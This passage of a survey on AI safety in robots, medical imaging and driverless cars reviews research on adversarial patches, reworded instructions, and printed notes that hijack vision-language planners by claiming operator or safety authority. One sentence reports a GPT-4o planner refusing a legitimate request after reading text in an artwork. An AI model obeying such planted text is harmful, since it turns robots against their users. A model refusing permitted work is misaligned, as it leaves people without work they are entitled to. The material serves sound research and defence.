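*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) divides such a model into a vision encoder for the camera image, a projector that converts the encoder's output into the form a language model uses for words, the language model itself, and an action head that produces the movement. If $x_t$ is the image at time $t$, $l$ the instruction and $f$ the whole model, the action is

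$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

The second equation describes the physical world. Each action changes the state $s_t$ (the positions of the arm and the objects) according to the physics $T$, and the next image shows the new state. A classifier's error on one X-ray does not affect the next X-ray, but a robot that knocks a cup while reaching for it has to continue with the cup in the wrong place, and the new scene may look unlike anything in its training data.

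Suppose each step has a 2% chance of a wrong action and a task takes 50 independent steps. The chance of a run without any error is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

To raise the chance of an error-free run to 95%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.1%. This estimate assumes that steps are independent, but in practice another error becomes more likely after one the arm doesn't correct. A run with errors can also still succeed, because the arm can correct many small errors on its next step.

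Because of this feedback, a network with low error on recorded data can still behave dangerously. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares designs for networks trained to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms, using 16 simulator runs per design. When training could adjust more of the image-processing network, the average error in predicting a surgeon's recorded movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point into the body rose from 6% to 69%, so the design with the lowest prediction error was the most dangerous of those compared.

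### A printed patch in view

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA, a freely available model, first in simulation and then on a real arm. The simulations used LIBERO, a widely used collection of tabletop tasks. The attacker could use information from inside the model but saw only the beginning of each run, and then had to use a single unchanging patch for the rest of it. When the attacker had 30 camera frames, the attack made the arm fail in an average of 81% of runs across four groups of tasks, with 1,000 runs per group.

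In one group of long tasks, the arm's first movement after the patch appeared was usually 30 to 60 degrees off its normal direction. Further errors then accumulated until many runs timed out. An older attack caused only brief deviations, and the arm typically recovered. Short, tightly constrained movements were also harder to disrupt because the arm could correct small deviations before the end.

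For the real arm, the team printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it facing the overhead camera. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The table shows how often the robot completed its task. They did not test a plain patch on the arm, so the drop in completed tasks could be partly due to the presence of any unfamiliar object. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes that control for a different white-box patch attack.

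| Test | No patch | Plain patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, benchmark tasks | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, real arm, bottle into pot | 72% | Not tested | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues, real arm, toy moved between bowls | 58% | Not tested | 8% |

The plain patch lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points, far less than the drops of 60 and 50 points that Wang and colleagues measured on hardware. So the particular pattern probably caused most of those drops too, though the two studies used different patches and settings.

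*Hidden in Plain Sight* also demonstrates the patch on a real arm that was placing a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers put the patch in view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch controlled the arm, but a demonstration doesn't give a success rate.

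An arm fails the task whether it stops short of the pot or sweeps it off the table, so none of these figures measures injury.

### Changed instructions

A user can unintentionally make a robot fail by rewording an instruction. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on simulated LIBERO tasks, with 50 arrangements of the scene for each phrase. The model turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Adding detail to an instruction can make failure less or more likely. An older model, π0, put an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of runs when the instruction called the eggplant purple and in 8% when it did not. On another task, adding "purple" lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points.

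Watts and Cui searched for phrases with large effects, so the phrases they report are extreme cases. Across ten tasks from π0.5's training, convoluted instructions reduced its average success rate from 97% to 47%. On 18 tasks outside its training, the success rate was 52% with standard wording and 48% with convoluted wording, a difference too small to measure reliably. The model may have learned to depend on exact phrases only in the tasks it was trained on.

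*CoBoVLA* (2026) compares published results on a larger set of paraphrases. Models that completed 97% to 99% of tasks with standard instructions completed only 46% to 76% with reworded ones. These failures may arise after the model has processed the language. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced one internal signal from a reworded run with the matching signal from a standard run. Success rose from 60% to 96%, and nearly all of the difference between the two runs' predicted actions disappeared. The model's language component apparently identified the right task, but its action component mishandled it.

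*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports the opposite problem, that models are largely insensitive to changes in wording because they tend to ignore the instruction altogether. The two findings are compatible. If the scene alone reveals the task, a model can score well by repeating a memorised movement, whatever the user types. In the tests used for the single-signal experiment, ten tasks shared the same scene, so the model had to use the instruction to tell them apart.

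In Morgan, Oh and colleagues' *Colosseum V2* (2026), a small controller called ACT performed almost as well with random English words as with the correct instruction. It would presumably also have continued the original task if told to do another. A model that passes a paraphrase test therefore needs a second test with a command for a different task.

### Misleading text in the scene

Some robots use a general vision-language model as a planner, which chooses an action for a separate controller to carry out. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a printed note could change which action the planner chose. They photographed a real workspace where a robot arm was supposed to put fruit in a blue basket and asked three models what the arm should do, but they never moved the arm.

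The notes produced the attacker's chosen outcome in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never produced that outcome, and neither did ordinary-looking labels. Notes invoking the authority of an operator or safety system misled GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. Both models were more vulnerable when the user's command stated the sorting rule, apparently because the note could then replace that rule.

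The success rate depends on whether the model takes account of the note and whether it then obeys:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mentions note}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{mentions note}).$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of its explanations and obeyed it in 76.7% of those, so it both mentioned and obeyed the note in about 27% of all its explanations. Qwen mentioned the note less often and obeyed it in only about a fifth of the explanations that mentioned it.

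The experiment had 5,670 trials, but each combination of model, photograph and command appeared ten times at the setting that makes answers least random. The repetitions add little evidence about how the models would respond to new scenes or notes.

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) traced how a recognition error affects which object a robot grasps in a simulated home. They put stickers with the name of the requested object near other objects. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and in some the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot stored the false label in its map, so the error persisted after the sticker left its view, much as a car with sign memory keeps a sign after detecting it once.

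The 67.8% figure applies to a narrow group of robots. The original robot used an object detector that the stickers could not fool, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP, a network that matches images with words. They also kept only the 59 of 1,199 episodes in which they could attribute a failure to the stickers, partly because the robot rarely completed the whole task even without an attack.

In Samarakoon and colleagues' experiment, covering all text in the image before the planner saw it stopped every attack, but a care robot may need to read a medicine label. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* reports tests on a small real arm in which a GPT-4o planner failed to act on relevant text and was misled by irrelevant text. The planner ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and moved the painted toy. In another test, words in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate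 request.

### From simulation to hardware

A real robot's camera and starting position rarely match the simulator exactly. *LIBERO-Plus* found that modest changes to either could reduce success rates from 95% to below 30%, even without an attacker.

Morgan and colleagues compared simulated and real results for ACT on five tasks under seven conditions, with 20 real attempts per combination. The simulator predicted absolute success rates poorly, explaining about half of the variation between conditions. It was better at predicting how much a change, such as a new table colour, would hurt performance. Measured as a share of normal success, the simulated and real effects differed by about 12 percentage points on average. This supports using simulators to compare disturbances, but ACT is not a vision-language-action model, and the result may not apply to one.

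Attacks using patches and written signs have remained effective on real machines. Wang and colleagues' printed patch made the arm fail in 88% and 92% of runs, close to the simulated rate, although the tasks differed. Burbano and colleagues' misleading signs succeeded more than 87% of the time on a real robotic vehicle and up to 95.5% of the time in simulation. The evidence that changing instructions affects real robots is weaker, since Watts and Cui measured task success only in simulation. Morgan and colleagues removed the instruction on real hardware, but ACT hardly used it anyway.

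### Surgical robots

*Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that surgeons control the robots hospitals use today. Headlines can obscure this. In July 2026, humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs, but surgeons controlled the robots throughout (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*).

Researchers have demonstrated more autonomy on animals and tissue. An earlier robot, STAR, stitched the intestines of live pigs under supervision, using engineered planning software and markers on the tissue. Kim, Chen and Hansen's *SRT-H* describes a robot with two levels of learned control, one that issues instructions in words and one that carries them out. The robot completed its part of a gallbladder operation without human intervention on all eight organs tested, which were outside a living body. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered,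 voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reports that each procedure involved 17 separate tasks, and that the robot recovered from misplaced instruments and coped when something obscured the surrounding tissue. These are useful robustness tests, but eight successes are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%.

Yee and colleagues then tested their network on four live rabbits, using an instrument that cuts tissue with electric current. The surgeon positioned the instruments, told the network the current phase of the operation and could take over at any time. The network completed the appendectomy in three rabbits, controlling the arms for 15 to 34 seconds in each. In the fourth, a joint limit stopped the arm before the network could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

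The surgeon had to supply the phase because the network meant to recognise it failed with the new camera, agreeing with the surgeon on only 24.6% of steps. In simulation, using a predicted phase instead of the correct one had cut the share of runs that safely reached and gripped the tissue from 81% to 25%. A vision-language-action model made for medical robots never reached that stage in 16 simulated runs. The camera failure is direct evidence of distribution shift in surgery, but these experiments did not test deliberate attacks, and none involved a human patient.

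### Failures without an alarm

In an earlier test by Yee and colleagues on a rabbit cadaver, the robot went wrong while its software kept running. The phase network jumped to the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds because the images differed from its training images. It was designed to move only forward through the phases, so it could not correct itself.

If the robot then acts on the wrong phase, that is a silent failure in Or's sense. Besides unfamiliar data, Or's review lists gradual sensor faults, hidden obstacles and objects that the model wrongly treats as usable. The review also warns that a model can assign high confidence to an action based on a false map of the room. The section on defences examines the independent checks that Or recommends.

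Very little has been recorded about how these robots perform in service. The real incidents in Or's review all involve road vehicles, and Or notes that none of those vehicles used a vision-language-action model. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports of robots hurting people, but a rate of harm can't be calculated from reports alone. Incident reports on surgical robots, which the section on clinical AI covers, provide little evidence about autonomy while surgeons control the machines.

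Laboratory trials are also far too few to fill the gap. He and colleagues cite a target of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure, by the calculation used earlier for Bensalem and colleagues' guarantee. Wang and colleagues made 50 attempts per task and condition. Even if none had failed, 50 attempts would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

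## Whether clinicians and drivers catch the errors

Many systems rely on a person to catch a network's mistakes, as in the rabbit operations, where a surgeon could take over from the robot at any time. A radiologist might do this by noticing that someone has tampered with a scan or that the software's answer is wrong. People can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

### Checking the scan and checking the answer

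Suppose an attacker adds an invisible perturbation $\delta$ to an X-ray $x$ that shows a tumour, and the network now reports "no finding". Because $\delta$ is invisible, the radiologist cannot detect the tampering by inspecting the scan, but the tumour also looks the same as before. The network's output therefore conflicts with what the radiologist can see. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may catch this kind of attack easily.

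A radiologist can catch the software's errors only by opening the scan in time, reading it independently and trusting that reading over the software's. This check also works less well on borderline scans.

An attacker can avoid a conflict between the network's output and the radiologist's reading by changing what the scan shows. If someone paints out the tumour, the radiologist sees healthy tissue, which matches the network's output. The radiologist then has to spot the forgery or find a clue elsewhere, such as in an earlier scan.

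### Spotting altered and synthetic images

Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of forgery on mammograms. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make realistic images by training against a second that learns to detect fakes. Their GAN inserted cancerous tissue into normal images and removed it from images of cancer. Among the images that a diagnostic network had originally classified correctly, the alterations changed its classification of 42 of the 44 cancer images and 209 of the 319 normal images, or 251 of 363 (69.1%) overall.

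When someone has erased a cancer from an image and the network finds none, the network has read the image correctly, so it is a little misleading to say that these images fooled it. Making the network more robust would not solve the problem, because the false information is in the image.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. They did not make a diagnosis. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and fake images and judged a new set of 440.

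| Years in breast imaging | Fakes identified, before training | Real images recognised, before training | Fakes identified, after training | Real images recognised, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The radiologist with 13 years' experience caught more fakes after training but also rejected more real images, so the training mostly made that reader more suspicious. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly got better at telling fake images from real ones. The images had lower resolution than normal mammograms, which may have hidden some clues.

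In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered three-dimensional CT scans of lungs. Their program cuts a small block out of the scan, blanks the centre and uses a GAN to fill it with either a tumour or healthy tissue that matches the surroundings. It then adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the block back. They also showed that an attacker could reach scans at a working hospital. In a covert test, they connected a device to the hospital's network and intercepted and altered images from a CT scanner.

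Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. They found cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and missed it in 94% of those with tumours removed. The researchers then told them about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, ten of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the additions and 87% of the removals. Elsewhere the paper gives these last two rates as 70% and 90%, apparently because those averages include a cancer-screening network that misdiagnosed every altered scan.

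Knowing about the attack helped less with removals, probably because a removed tumour leaves nothing suspicious to examine. Together, the three radiologists identified only 2 of 30 removals, and they reported five more in places nobody had altered. Cruder forgeries were easier to catch. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten but also called three of ten real scans fake.

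Tordjman and colleagues (2026) gave 17 radiologists 264 X-rays in two sets, each half real and half entirely synthetic. The radiologists first assessed one set without knowing the study's purpose, and seven of the 17 (41%) mentioned without prompting that it included AI-generated images. News coverage widely repeated that 41% detected the fakes. That figure is a share of the radiologists, but the wording in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that published the study, leaves it unclear whether it refers to images or people.

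Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they correctly classified 75% of a set that mixed real images with fakes made by ChatGPT, where guessing would give 50%. When the fakes were chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised image generator, they classified 70% correctly. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no measurable difference. Typical signs of a fake included overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines.

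A fully synthetic X-ray would be harder to pass off as real in a hospital than in this test. Zhou and colleagues point out that a patient's earlier images and notes can expose a replacement. The results are more worrying for lawsuits or insurance claims, where the person judging an image may have nothing to compare it with.

### Overruling a wrong answer

Automation bias makes software errors harder to catch, even when nobody has tampered with the scan. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The software missed the cancer in 14 of them. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI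 to 39% with it.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on these cases with the software and 0.47 without it. This difference is small compared with the loss of 32 percentage points in sensitivity, so reduced searching may not fully explain that loss.

False alarms did not have the same effect. On 14 cases where the software wrongly marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, a healthy woman. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her for more tests without AI, but only two with it. The software had marked three areas on her images but scored them at 35 or less out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

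Every reader worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the results. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the study used one company's software and that the readers had little experience of working with AI. The researchers also chose the cases so that the software missed 14 of 40 cancers, which makes the study a poor guide to its overall effect in a clinic. Let $m$ be the share of cancers that the software misses and $g$ the gain in sensitivity, in percentage points, on those it marks. If the loss on missed cancers is always 32 points, the software helps readers find more cancers overall when

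$$(1-m)\,g > 32m.$$

If the software misses 10% of cancers, a gain of about 4 points on the others is enough to offset the loss on those it misses. If it misses 35%, as in this test, the gain must exceed 17 points. AI support can therefore be useful despite automation bias. In another eye-tracking study, described by RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women more accurately with AI support than without it.

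If an attacker makes the software miss a patient's cancer, that patient gets only the loss and none of the benefit. But the loss might be smaller than 32 points, because cancers that software misses without an attack may be harder for people to see than one an attacker hides. Neither eye-tracking study tested this.

Other experiments have used deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These drops probably overstate the harm wrong advice does compared with working without AI,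 because correct advice may have raised the 80% and 82% figures.

Asking doctors to read the scan before they see the software's advice does not fully prevent them from following its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on six radiologists who received advice that was wrong by one category in 30% of cases. They followed the wrong advice 36.1% of the time when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it only after an initial reading, they still changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases. Both rates roughly halved when the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that influenced the software, but this was the last of three rounds, so practice may have contributed.

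Clinicians can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors who had categorised a breast image correctly changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. Reliance on AI varies between settings. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

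### Drivers who supervise

A driver has one advantage over a radiologist because an attack on the camera's digital image does not change the view through the windscreen. A driver who is paying attention can see that the car is doing the wrong thing, but may have only a few seconds to react. The safety driver's inattention was a central issue in the fatal 2018 crash of a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, which the section on vehicles in service covers.

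The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, measured drivers' attention in two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed. They ate, groomed themselves or used devices more often with the system on than with it off. The researchers split them into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Distraction increased over the month in two groups, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The third group had improved attention reminders, but its members also often drove on highways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the reminders.

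In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles in total with Autopilot on. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. During about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it with enough force for the sensor to detect. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, but they also looked away from the road more often around the warnings, so force on the wheel was a poor measure of attention.

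On average, drivers responded to a reminder within about three seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 94 metres. This response time is not the same as takeover time, which is how long a driver needs to regain proper control after a request or a hazard. Nudging the wheel is much easier than working out why the car is drifting and correcting it. A Level 2 car that has misread the road may also give no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem first. The studies are good evidence that drivers stop paying attention, but they do not show how often drivers fail to correct a dangerous error.

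The cars were 2017 and 2020 models, and newer systems may monitor drivers better. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, and announces a study of over 230 drivers, each for up to 18 months. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when they steer are less willing to step in than drivers whose systems let them share the steering.

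### Remote assistants

Companies that operate driverless cars employ remote assistants. In letters to US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and other companies described what these assistants can do. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the car and can suggest a path around an obstacle, but they do not steer or watch the cars continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice. About 70 are on duty at any time for over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Tesla's assistants can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

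A remote assistant typically takes seconds to answer, including the time needed to look at the scene, so Waymo's letter states that remote assistance is not designed for avoiding collisions. Remote assistance also helps only when the car sends a request. Someone looking at the camera image might easily recognise a stop sign covered in stickers, but if the car has misread the sign with high confidence, nothing prompts it to send a request.

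The assistant can also make the mistake. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, the car then sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

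*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that this incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report also criticises Waymo for employing assistants in the Philippines, where the median connection delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the United States. But distance does not explain the error in Austin, because that assistant was in Michigan.

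The safety researcher Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help. The label is imperfect because Waymo's assistants do not supervise the car continuously. But the Austin case supports his underlying point that a remote person can share responsibility for what the car does. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene, so it is unknown how often this happens.

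## Vehicles in service: crash rates and investigated failures

Companies can keep their remote assistance figures private, but since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required them to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It does not require them to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, so researchers can calculate a crash rate for its cars but not for those of its competitors.

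### Waymo's crash rate

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The study found that Waymo did not do significantly worse in any type of crash.

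By June 2026, the distance had grown to 271.3 million miles. On its safety website, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer crashes. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so the number expected from human drivers is

$$\frac{55}{0.9482} \approx 58,$$

and Waymo had about three. Chance has a large effect on such a small number. If serious crashes are independent, three of them are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, which means a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Even the low end is a large improvement.

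Crashes with any injury are more common, so they give a better idea of where the difference lies.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

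Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. The review relies on Waymo's own crash reports.

### The human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury rate by 0.68. That gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The figures for serious injuries are not corrected for underreporting.

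Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. If $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in area $i$ and $r_i$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

$$b = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk. It also cannot correct for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

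According to Quartz, critics object that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, that severe crashes are too few for firm conclusions, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The best reply to the last objection is an IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which excluded the scrapes that companies must report but ordinary drivers do not.

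The researchers counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The judgement is subjective, but they would have had to overlook about 140 crashes for the two rates to be equal. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates below those of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own study reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and IIHS did not weight the human rate towards the streets Waymo uses most. Both support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but the size of the difference in San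 Francisco is much less certain than Waymo's figure suggests.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo answers that these are the drivers on the road now. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That comparison excludes old cars but not drunk or tired drivers. Robotaxis also travel empty some of the time, so fewer people can be hurt. This cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

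The limits on where the cars drive are a harder objection to answer. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Low crash rates in Phoenix are weak evidence of safety in a Chicago snowstorm, just as test accuracy at one hospital is weak evidence of accuracy at another. Two recalls in 2026 concerned conditions of this kind. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) describes the recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles that might drive onto flooded roads. The other recall concerned construction zones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

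The statistics also leave out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, to match police data, which do not count untouched vehicles. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it was not qualified to drive. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI concludes that most of Waymo's mistakes involve stopping in a bad place. A stopped car can contribute to a crash without being touched, so leaving these crashes out probably makes robotaxis look safer than they are, though nobody has measured by how much.

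### Too few miles to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that they need a separate calculation. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published it in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was $F = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. A car with exactly that rate gets through $n$ miles without a death with probability $(1-F)^n$. For 95% confidence that the car's true rate is lower, that probability must be at most 5%:

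$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By late 2025, Waymo was covering almost 15 million miles a month, according to Understanding AI. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about a year and a half.

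But the calculation requires that nobody dies in those miles, and at least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes a crash in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man. On September 14, 2025, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another car then struck the rider and drove off. Waymo's data to June 2026 include only about three serious crashes, a category that covers deaths, so there can be few, if any, fatal crashes in the data besides these two.

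Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, which is lower than 1.09. But the 95% upper limit for two events is 6.3, so the true rate could be as high as

$$\frac{6.3}{271.3 \text{ million}} \approx 2.3 \text{ per 100 million miles}.$$

The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash. The human figure includes every death, regardless of fault, so it would be unfair to compare it with only the deaths that a Waymo caused. That count would be zero, with an upper limit of 1.10, almost exactly the RAND target. The human figure also includes deaths on freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. Waymo makes no claim about deaths and says it has not driven enough miles to do so.

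Estimating a death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, requires data on about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take Waymo 49 years to drive at its late-2025 pace. Each new software version also changes how the car drives, making earlier miles less relevant.

### Tempe and San Francisco

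Crash rates measure how often a system fails, and investigators can sometimes identify which part failed. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that damaged public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at roughly 44 miles per hour. A car braking firmly at that speed stops in about 30 metres.

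The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing elsewhere. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would continue into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but the engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking.

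The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the safety driver looking at a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate management of safety risks among the contributing factors. Nobody had tampered with the scene or the car. The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, so the system would have passed a test of detection alone.

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. A side camera showed her legs, but the software did not track them as part of a person. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to study the crash, concluded that an attentive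 human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have stayed put to check. Again, no attacker was involved, and pulling over would have been sensible after most minor collisions.

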